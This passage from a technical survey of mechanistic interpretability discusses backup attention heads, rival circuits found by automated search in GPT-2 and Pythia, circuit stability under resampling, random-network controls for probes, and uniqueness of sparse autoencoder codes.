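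A Shapley value averages over situations that an explanation may need to distinguish. In another network, A might always add 2 and B always add 1, regardless of the other. The Shapley values would again be 2 and 1, although this network has no backup. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell that B does nothing in normal runs of the original network.

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined if two causes both occur and either would have been enough, as when two stones hit a window together. They call it preemption if one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it otherwise, as with A and B. The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it, but this gives the wrong answer in both cases. If the outcome is "the logit is at least 2", cutting A makes no difference, because B compensates.

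McGrath and colleagues suggest that Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation could help decide which component is responsible. In the version Halpern favoured in 2016, we may hold some of the other variables at their actual values while we change the suspected cause. B actually contributed 0. If we hold it at 0 and cut A, the logit falls to 0, so A is a cause of the outcome. B is not a cause, because cutting it changes nothing. The direct effect works in a similar way, but it holds everything else fixed, whereas Halpern lets us choose which variables to hold.

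The theory handles overdetermination differently. In an OR gate where both inputs are on, holding one input at its actual value keeps the output on, so neither input is a cause by itself. The two inputs together are the cause, and each is part of it. This seems a sensible way to describe two circuits that both run and are each sufficient for the output. But the theory identifies causes of a particular outcome in a particular run, so it does not imply that B is irrelevant to the network in general.

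### Ablating components together

A backup that does nothing in normal runs can be impossible to find by testing components one at a time. Gong and colleagues proved that such a backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and effects when ablated alone. In the example above, B looks just like an irrelevant component until A is cut, after which cutting B causes a drop of 2.

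On IOI, ablating the name movers and the eight backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate ablations. Gong and colleagues used this kind of interaction to search for backups. They measured how much each head matters before and after ablating the name movers, then ranked the heads by the increase. This method placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

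The researchers tested whether any damage of that size would have made the same heads more important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth to the name movers whose ablation hurt the task about as much and changed the output by a similar amount. Ablating the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups, with a success rate of 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, in which compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

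The main obstacle to joint ablation is the number of runs it requires. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and testing every subset is infeasible. Gong and colleagues' method avoids this search because the researcher chooses in advance which heads to remove. It needs two runs for each of the other 141 heads plus two shared runs, or 284 for each batch of sentences. It can find substitutes for a known circuit but won't discover a pair of components that nobody suspected.

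The method also worked less well outside the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with a direct measure of repair for four kinds of heads. The two agreed more often than not in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Even on IOI, the completed circuit is not unique. Gong and colleagues measured how far a circuit's response to losing the name movers differed from the full model's. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for Wang and colleagues' circuit. Adding the eight heads whose importance increased most after the ablation reduced the gap to 0.24, and adding the eight that were most important after it reduced the gap to 0.18. But the effect of ablating this last set on the model's outputs was much less similar to the effect of ablating the known backups. A circuit can therefore match the model's response to one ablation without containing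 the heads that normally produce that response.

### Naming the effect

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct effect and perfect repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Anyone with access to the model can calculate both the direct effect and the effect after repair, but there is no definite answer to how important the head is until someone specifies which effect they mean.

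Several common inferences fail for this reason. "We ablated this head and nothing happened, so the model doesn't use it" is false of A if B is a perfect substitute. "This head writes the answer, so the model needs it" is false of the name movers, since the model can do IOI without them. Ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one can put a head with good backups below a minor head with none. A related problem arises when a component's activation is replaced with its value from another input. The measured effect also includes interactions with other components, which on IOI can make a component look useless or inflate its importance (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*).

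The IOI results are clear and compatible when stated more narrowly, without calling the name movers "the" mechanism. In normal runs, the name movers copy the right name to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit difference by 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 11% in Gong and colleagues' version. Preventing the backup heads from responding lowers it by a further 0.57 logits.

A rough answer is enough for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs in it. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair will seldom hide them. Repair is more likely to hide borderline components, or components in narrow tasks where it is nearly complete.

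A total effect also depends on what replaces the component's output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on true statements and 6 on false ones. Setting it to 5 removes the signal, but setting it to 0 on a true statement moves it further from 6, so later layers may respond as if the statement were even more clearly true. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, that ablation is a dose of 5, when the normal dose is 1. Two researchers who ablate this neuron using different replacement values could therefore get opposite results and both be right about the effect they measured.

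## Searching one language model for rival circuits

Ablating several components together can reveal substitutes for a known circuit. Researchers can also run an automated circuit search many times on one model and compare the results. Two papers from 2026, both co-written by Jingcheng Niu, did this and reached conclusions that sound opposite. Chen, Jin and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, concluded that a language model contains many competing mechanisms for a single task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, concluded that very different circuits can all be samples of the same computation.

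### A penalty for overlap

Chen and colleagues treat GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to one later component. An attention head has separate incoming edges for its queries, keys and values. A circuit is a subset of the graph's edges. The researchers score a circuit on indirect object identification (IOI) by setting every other edge to zero and checking whether the network still gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, a test that random guessing would pass 50% of the time.

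The search assigns each edge e an adjustable number lₑ, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, roughly the chance of keeping that edge. Training then adjusts these numbers, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

- The fidelity term is high when the circuit gets the task wrong.
- The sparsity term is the average of σ(lₑ) over all edges, so it favours small circuits.
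- The completeness term is high when the rest of the network can still do the task without the circuit.
- The overlap term adds up σ(lₑ) only over edges that earlier circuits used, and divides by the total number of edges.

The λs set the weight of each term. Keeping a new edge adds a penalty of λ_s, while keeping one from an earlier circuit adds λ_s + λ_o. The search can therefore reuse an edge, but only if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

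For IOI, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both scored 100%. They share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. Without the penalty, two runs with different random seeds overlapped by 18.5%.

For eight other sets of prompts, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%. Most of the sets tested grammatical agreement, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". One tested prediction of the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

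The researchers then ran the IOI search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges each and together used 7,382 different edges, but only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. Even without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that repeated searches do not converge on a single underlying mechanism.

### What the shared edges do

Those 11 edges score over 90% on their own, so the other 900 or so edges in a typical circuit add less than ten points of accuracy. If every search found the same 11 edges and added 900 others almost at random, the circuits would barely overlap, yet they would all share the edges that account for most of their accuracy.

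The completeness results are also evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the entire first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. If the second circuit were a separate route to the answer, it should still have worked. Either it needs some of the 96 shared edges, or the thousands of other edges still in the model interfere with it.

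The search discourages circuits that contain only one independent route. In the OR gate, where A and B each suffice, the circuit {A} fails the completeness test because B still works after A is removed. A search that rewards completeness will tend to include enough edges that removing them breaks both routes.

The two circuits also use many of the same components. They contain 68% and 73% of the model's components (heads, MLP layers and other nodes), and these sets overlap by 64%. The circuits differ mainly in which connections between components (edges) they keep. For the Python task, the components overlap by 93% and the edges by 11%.

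A stricter target makes circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, to find IOI circuits. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% when the circuits had to match only the task answer, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. On the Python task, the figure rose from 11% to 34%. The researchers explain that the second target forces a circuit to keep edges that affect other parts of the output. The result also fits the principle that asking more questions rules out more explanations. But an overlap of 34% still leaves room for quite different circuits.

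### Sums that collide

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical argument for expecting rival circuits. It assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, so a circuit's effect is the sum of those amounts. A large network has so many possible circuits that some of their sums must be nearly equal.

Suppose eight edges add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.8 to the right name's lead over the wrong one. They form 70 circuits of four edges. The smallest total is 1.0 and the largest is 2.6, which leaves only 17 possible totals, so at least five circuits must share one. Two of the circuits that collide have no edge in common:

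0.1 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.8

0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8

With a second prompt, on which the edges contribute different amounts, a collision has to occur on both prompts at once. There could then be 17 × 17 = 289 pairs of totals for only 70 circuits, and counting no longer guarantees a collision. In general, the proof divides the possible outputs into at most

(2sB/δ + 1)ᴰ

boxes, where s is the number of edges in a circuit, B is the largest contribution of any edge, δ is the tolerance, and D is the number of outputs to match across all prompts. Two circuits must collide if there are more circuits than boxes, and a stronger version of this condition guarantees a pair with little overlap.

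The number of boxes grows quickly with D. For simplicity, the proof counts one edge per head or MLP layer, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small. Even with a tolerance as large as the biggest single contribution, the proof guarantees collisions only up to about 20 prompts. The counting argument doesn't show that collisions occur with more prompts, though they may well, because an edge probably contributes similar amounts on similar prompts.

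A collision also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, not that either matches the full model. In the example, both give a lead of 1.8, while all eight edges together give 3.6. Two circuits that both choose the wrong name can also collide. The theorem separately assumes that the circuits' outputs are close to the full model's, which is much of what one would want to prove. It also assumes that contributions add up linearly near the intact model, although the circuits in the experiments leave out about 96% of the model's edges.

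### Three edges on one path

Chen and colleagues searched the 11 common edges for the smallest set that could still do the task, and found a circuit with only three edges:

input → first MLP layer → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

The circuit scores 86.7% on indirect object identification (IOI), which is remarkable for three edges out of 32,500. But its attention head is the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues studied, which normally makes the right answer less likely.

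The circuit's wiring suggests that the same head can help when it is on its own by suppressing whichever name appears more often. Nothing reaches its queries or keys, so it attends equally to every token so far. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has 14 tokens, one of which is "Mary" and two of which are "John". Suppose that full attention to a name would lower its logit by 7. Mary's logit then falls by 0.5 and John's by 1, so the circuit correctly predicts "Mary".

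This explanation, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not give, is easy to test. On a sentence that names Mary three times and John twice, the three-edge circuit should choose John. If it does, the circuit is a real property of the weights but does not describe how GPT-2 performs the task, because setting the other edges to zero has reversed the head's role. The same concern applies to the larger circuits. Running a circuit with everything else set to zero cannot establish Chen and colleagues' claim that the rival circuits, unlike backup heads, are active during normal operation.

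Cutting the three edges from the otherwise intact model gives a strange result:

| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The edges lie on a single path, so cutting any one of them stops the signal from travelling along it. If the path mattered only as a whole, one cut would do as much damage as three. The paper concludes that no single edge is indispensable, but does not explain why a second cut on a broken path causes a 68-point drop.

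Backups could produce this pattern if each edge had a substitute that depended on the other two, but the researchers don't identify any. The final accuracy is also well below 50%, so the damaged model usually prefers the wrong name. A model that had lost information about the names should be guessing between them, and removing a head that suppresses the right name should, if anything, raise accuracy. Before building on this result, one would want to repeat the experiment with average values in place of zeros and trace what reaches the output after two cuts.

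With all three edges banned, the search found no circuit that scored above 80% on the full IOI task. Chen and colleagues then split the sentences by the order of the names. In ABBA sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, the right answer is the first name mentioned, and in BABA sentences it is the second. Searching each group separately produced accurate circuits without the three edges. They take this as evidence that the model does not need these edges.

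Splitting the sentences into ABBA and BABA sets makes the task much easier. A circuit for ABBA sentences could succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting which name appears twice. That rule would score 50% on the full task. Testing the ABBA circuit on BABA sentences would show whether it uses this shortcut.

### Common words and rare words

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. A model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. It then has to produce the target word. They drew words from four frequency bands, matched for length, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They extracted 75 circuits, using three samples of words for each condition and five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

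The study used ACDC, a method that goes through the model's edges and cuts each one that barely affects the output. A cut edge carries its value from a scrambled version of the prompt instead of zero. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by 37% on average, compared with 39% for circuits from the same band, so differences in how the model handles rare and common words probably explain little of the mismatch. The gap between the two figures was statistically reliable in all five models but never exceeded about three percentage points.

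The researchers then tested the band-specific edges, those that appeared in only one condition, by adding them to the edges that appeared in all five. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 76 points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Edges that seemed specific to rare words were therefore almost as useful for common ones. Only 1% to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three samples, so most of them were probably accidents of the search.

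Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common bands, but only 72% in the other direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the somewhat larger size of the circuits for rarer words. In a second task, making a verb agree with its subject, the circuits for rarer words weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

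How much accuracy the shared core recovers depends on how the core is defined. Edges common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Edges found in at least three of the five closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. In those models, the core that recovers nearly all of the accuracy therefore includes edges that some of the circuits lack.

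The copying score requires the target to be the model's top choice out of its whole vocabulary, while the IOI score requires only a choice between two names. This difference helps explain why the strict core recovers so little here when 11 edges were enough for over 90% on IOI.

Interchange interventions gave evidence that doesn't depend on ACDC. The researchers ran the model on a prompt from one band and replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the copied prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is good evidence that the answer has a common format by that point, but weaker evidence about how the model arrived at it.

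### Could these tests detect two mechanisms?

A study that finds no difference has to show that it could have found one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different parts. Removing attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. The researchers then ran the same search and tests as before on these six models:

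| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | 79% | 21% |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 57.7% |

Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that differ as much as attention and MLPs. Two competing routes through similar attention heads would be harder to distinguish, and the control doesn't show that the tests could tell them apart.

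In the word-frequency experiment, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for a circuit on its own band. It detected a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points for band-specific edges. When zeros replaced the scrambled values, the advantage was at most 1.2 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from the ablation method. This is plausible, but with zeros the accuracy of the three largest models also fell to almost zero, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

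The circuits also treat an edge as the same at every position in the prompt, so the transfer test would miss cases where rare and common words used the same edge at different positions. A separate check found slight differences of this kind. The study could not detect different features within the same component either. Its conclusion is about which connections matter for two simple tasks in one family of models.

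### Scoring components instead of connections

Many studies score a circuit by its components, or nodes. If a search selects one edge from a head, they keep all of that head's outgoing edges when they test the circuit. Suppose a head sends its output to 20 later components, and the search selects only one of those edges. Scoring by nodes keeps all 20, while scoring by edges would keep only the selected one, so node scoring gives the circuit credit for 19 connections it does not include.

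Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on the edges common to all five conditions. Scoring by nodes instead of edges raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly perfect.

Node scoring would also hide much of the disagreement between Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits. Since each contains around 70% of the nodes, keeping every edge from those nodes would restore most of the model and make the two circuits look similar. This may not matter to someone who only claims that certain heads are important, but anyone who claims to know how information flows between those heads should score edges.

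### One circuit for two mechanisms

Both studies test whether several circuits can represent one mechanism. One circuit can also represent several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset and searched for a single circuit. One task was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model must name the object in a given box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C".

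Each circuit had 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B. Its score was the share of the model's normal logit difference that it recovered, where 1 is complete recovery.

| Circuit found on | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit fails on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit fails on addition, but the mixed circuit does well on both. About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appear in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. It is therefore largely two circuits combined, although measuring its faithfulness does not reveal this.

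A model may also use different mechanisms for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentences or replacing names with single letters. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other or that they partly overlap. In the remaining 7, neither did, which makes these pairs the best candidates for different mechanisms within one task. Four of the seven involved IOI, and each model had at least one.

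Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a pair would transfer in both directions, one or neither. The median overlap was 45% for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 55% for one direction and 54% for both. In the largest Pythia model, by comparison, circuits with 37% overlap performed the same function for words of different frequencies.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which edges seem important for each one and searching for a circuit in each group. The grouping largely separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of these cases, compared with two for random groups. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones, so the method is better for suggesting hypotheses than for counting mechanisms.

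### Circuits that are not specific to their task

A circuit can also be important without being specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions. They then compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

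When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage on average than other tasks' circuits with one search method, and 5.4 points more with another. This is largely because the circuits shared most of their parts. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. These layers may do general work that almost any task requires.

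Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific to their task, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts made up about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. For circuits made of whole components, the equivalent share was 78% to 89%.

The choice of method also affected which circuits were found. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while those that one method found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Judging mechanisms by overlap alone would therefore make addition and IOI seem more alike than two analyses of IOI.

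The apparent conflict between these results and Rai and colleagues' finding that an addition circuit fails on entity binding reflects a difference in method. Li and Subramani remove a circuit and measure which tasks suffer, so a circuit made of general-purpose components will seem to matter for almost every task. Rai and colleagues keep the circuit and test what it can still do, and general-purpose components are not enough to perform a particular task. Success on another condition is therefore better evidence of a common mechanism than damage to both conditions. This favours Bayat Makou and colleagues' transfer test, which also keeps the circuit and measures what it can do.

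### Separate routes or spare edges

The two main studies both find that many sets of edges can reproduce a behaviour, and both warn against calling any one of them *the* circuit. But Chen and colleagues treat circuits with little overlap as distinct mechanisms that compete within the model, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat them as different selections of edges from one computation.

This is partly a disagreement about what "mechanism" means. If a mechanism is an algorithm plus the place where it runs, two copies of an algorithm in different heads are two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues put more weight on whether circuits can replace one another. By that standard, the two copies would count as one mechanism.

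The model could contain separate routes that each work without the other, or one main route plus many edges that a search may include or leave out. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are compatible with separate routes, but that only targeted ablation of several circuits would provide specific evidence for such routes.

Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits would be a good place to start. Call them A and B. The experiment would cut different groups of edges from the intact model, replacing them with values from other sentences, and compare the damage with that from random sets of the same size:

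| Edges cut | If A and B are separate routes | If A and B share one main route |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,062 only in A | Model still works | Model still works |
| The 1,193 only in B | Model still works | Model still works |
| Both of these groups | Model fails | Model still works |
| The 96 in both | Model still works | Model fails |

The third and fourth rows are the informative ones. If the model survives the third test, it might have a third route, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with more circuits. The fourth test helps rule out a third route, because a model with another route should also survive losing the 96 shared edges.

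If the model fails in the third test, it needs at least one of the two groups, but A and B could still run the same algorithm in different places. To check whether they do, one could run each circuit alone on sentences for which plausible algorithms give different results. The earlier sentence about Mary's house is one example, because only one of the two rules for IOI gives an answer there.

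## Running the same analysis twice

Chen and colleagues deliberately pushed their searches towards different circuits. Researchers more often run a search once, on one dataset with one choice of settings, and publish the circuit it returns. Repeating the search with slightly different prompts or settings shows how much of the result depends on those choices. The same check applies to tools that look for features.

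### From scores to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like an average height calculated from a sample of people. A typical search has three steps:

1. On each prompt, score every edge by how much the output changes when that edge carries its value from a corrupted version of the prompt.
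2. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
3. Keep the edges with the highest averages, subject to rules such as a maximum size.

Computing exact scores takes two runs of the model per edge per prompt, or about 65,000 runs for one prompt in GPT-2 small. Most searches therefore use an approximation such as edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP measures the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the edge's value, then multiplies that rate by the full size of the change. This estimate is inaccurate when the response isn't linear, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages the rate at several points between the original prompt and the corrupted one.

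Edge scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt. Méloux and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) on IOI and on a "greater-than" task, where the model has to complete a date range with a later year. In GPT-2 small, the coefficient was often close to 0.5 for exact scores and above 1 for EAP. Exact scores have no measurement error, so the 0.5 reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from one prompt to another. The average over all possible prompts is a definite number, but a search has to estimate it from a sample.

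The third step can turn a small error in the averages into a different circuit. Suppose two edges have true averages of 0.50 and 0.48, and the circuit has room for only one. If their scores vary independently across prompts, each with a standard deviation equal to its average, a search with 100 prompts picks the weaker edge about 39% of the time. With 10,000 prompts, this falls to about 0.2%. But if both true averages were exactly 0.50, the search would pick each edge half the time, however many prompts the researcher used. The first case is sampling error and the second is non-identifiability, and a researcher who sees only two disagreeing runs cannot tell which one caused the disagreement.

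### Resampling the prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap to measure sampling error. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, allowing repeats, until each new dataset was the same size as the original. They then ran EAP-IG on each new dataset. The models were GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

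Circuits from different resamples overlapped by 0.56 on average, about the same as two 20-edge circuits that share 14 edges (0.54). When the researchers reworded the prompts instead, the average overlap was 0.80, close to sharing 18 edges out of 20. The rewording average excludes the agreement task, whose prompts were too simple to reword. Across the combinations of model and task included in both averages, the average overlap was 0.43 for resampling and 0.80 for rewording.

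Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is strange. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism persists when prompts are reworded. But the circuits also differed greatly in quality. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's. On IOI, the two Llama models' circuits had errors of 0.66 and 0.69 with resampled prompts but only 0.16 and 0.18 with reworded ones. Errors were similarly high for circuits found on the original IOI data, so resampling probably didn't cause them. The comparison is therefore partly between circuits that mostly fail and ones that mostly work.

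Here are some of the bootstrap results by task:

| Task and model | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 |

If two circuits both fail to reproduce what the model does, the differences between them are not evidence that the model has two valid explanations. This rules out the second row as evidence, even though its circuits overlap the least. The first row is better evidence, because its circuits usually match the model and still differ in about one edge in five.

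The Llama agreement circuits in the fourth row are much more stable than the greater-than circuits, but they disagree with the model on 80% of prompts. In the last row, the search with its usual settings returned a circuit with a single edge, which makes its perfect stability less impressive.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed how they approximated the scores, whether they combined them with a sum or a median, and what they substituted for an edge's normal value. They compared each of seven circuits with the group's median circuit. In the instruction-trained Llama model, the lowest overlap was 0.071 on IOI and 0.086 on greater-than.

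The IOI circuits had errors of about 0.7, so again both of the conflicting explanations fail. The greater-than result is more informative, because both circuits had errors of about 0.2. One has 10 edges, the other has 28, and they share three. Even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, their overlap would have been only 0.36. When circuits differ this much in size, the number of shared edges is easier to interpret than the overlap.

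GPT-2 small gives the clearest results on IOI. The number of shared edges follows from the overlaps and sizes in the paper:

| Method | Edges | Shared with the median circuit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, three variants | 20 | 20 | 0.11–0.12 |
| EAP-IG, averages taken at each position | 21 | 18 | 0.14 |
| Rates averaged at the two endpoints only | 19 | 16 | 0.11 |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG applied to activations | 5 | 1 | 0.10 |

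Most of these methods largely agree, and three return exactly the same 20 edges. The exception is the five-edge circuit in the last row, which matches the model as often as the others but shares only one edge with the median circuit. This is the study's best example of very different circuits performing equally well. Neither error rate shows whether the circuit works the same way as it does inside the intact model. Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit had the same problem.

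The disagreement also has limits. For the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once and collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least a tenth of the circuits, and the most common one appeared in 91.5%. The circuits therefore differ in which edges they include from a small set. The researchers acknowledge that their overlap measure could miss a stable core surrounded by edges that hardly matter, because it counts every edge equally.

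Some settings change what the analysis measures as well as its result. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the representation of each token. The circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlaps varied most when the noise amplitude was about 0.2. An edge can be important for carrying large disturbances but unimportant for small ones, so two circuits found with different amounts of noise may both be right.

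### A minimum standard for stability

Méloux and colleagues say that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, because small samples or rough approximations could cause some of the variation. In GPT-2 small, the overlaps sometimes clustered around separate values. We would expect this pattern if the search were switching between a few distinct circuits, but a few borderline edges could also produce it.

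They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit report its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap resamples and how much its error varies. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings and show how changing the intervention affects the results. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for a circuit to count as stable.

Of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap experiment, only the agreement task in GPT-2 small, which has a one-edge circuit, meets this standard. The standard also needs a limit on error. Otherwise the Llama agreement circuits, which are usually wrong, would come closer to passing than the greater-than circuits, which are usually right.

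### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should similarly check interpretability tools by running them on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question.

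This checks whether a tool always finds the same pattern, even in networks that have learned nothing. Repeating the analysis would miss this problem because the results would look perfectly stable.

The proposed test is simple. Researchers make copies of a network with random weights, apply the same tool to every copy, and count how many score at least as well as the trained network. With B copies,

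p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 copies out of 100 do as well as the trained network, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Getting below the usual threshold of 0.05 takes at least 20 copies, since the smallest possible p with 20 is 1/21.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to linear probes. The first probes used BERT's activations to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. They did much better than chance at every layer, but their results at every layer were statistically indistinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies of the model. Probes for each word's part of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. Much of this information is in the words themselves, and random layers preserve it. The other layers may well contain the information too, but a probe's success there is not evidence that the model learned to compute it.

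In a third experiment, probes on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The randomised copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. These embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's later layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they do add something, but much of the location information was already in the embeddings.

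Besides randomising the whole model, a researcher can randomise a single block of layers, rotate the activations, shuffle the labels or use a copy from partway through training. These controls test different things. Shuffled labels, for example, show how well a tool can fit meaningless categories, while a partly trained copy shows whether a pattern appears before the model is any good at the task.

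Other tools also fail this kind of test, including flexible alignment maps and sparse autoencoders, which have found apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers. Passing the test is little evidence that an explanation is unique. In the OR gate, for example, the circuits {A} and {B} would both easily beat a random network.

### When a dictionary has only one reading

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers use it because many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and they hope that each feature will have one meaning. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the features, an activation vector x becomes

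x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where at most m of the strengths z are nonzero. Researchers call the list of strengths a code.

Whether a code is unique depends on the dictionary's spark, the size of the smallest set of features that are linearly dependent. Features are linearly dependent if one can combine them, with strengths that aren't all zero, to get exactly zero. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, state the classical condition:

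spark > 2m

If this holds, no activation has two different codes with m or fewer features. If one did, subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of at most 2m features that adds up to zero, so the spark would be 2m or less.

A dictionary of three features in a plane shows how uniqueness can fail:

- France = (1, 0)
- wine = (0, 1)
- Bordeaux = (0.6, 0.8)

Any two of these are linearly independent, but the three together are dependent because Bordeaux equals 0.6 × France + 0.8 × wine. The spark is therefore 3. If only one feature can be active at a time, every code is unique because 3 is greater than 2 × 1. If two can be active, uniqueness would require a spark greater than 4, which is impossible in a plane.

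Now take the activation (1.6, 0.8). It has two codes with two features each:

1.6 × France + 0.8 × wine

1 × France + 1 × Bordeaux

Both codes are exact and use only positive strengths. Preferring the smaller total strength would break the tie in favor of the second code, whose total is 2 compared with 2.4 for the first, but the activation itself does not indicate whether the text was about French wine in general or Bordeaux in particular.

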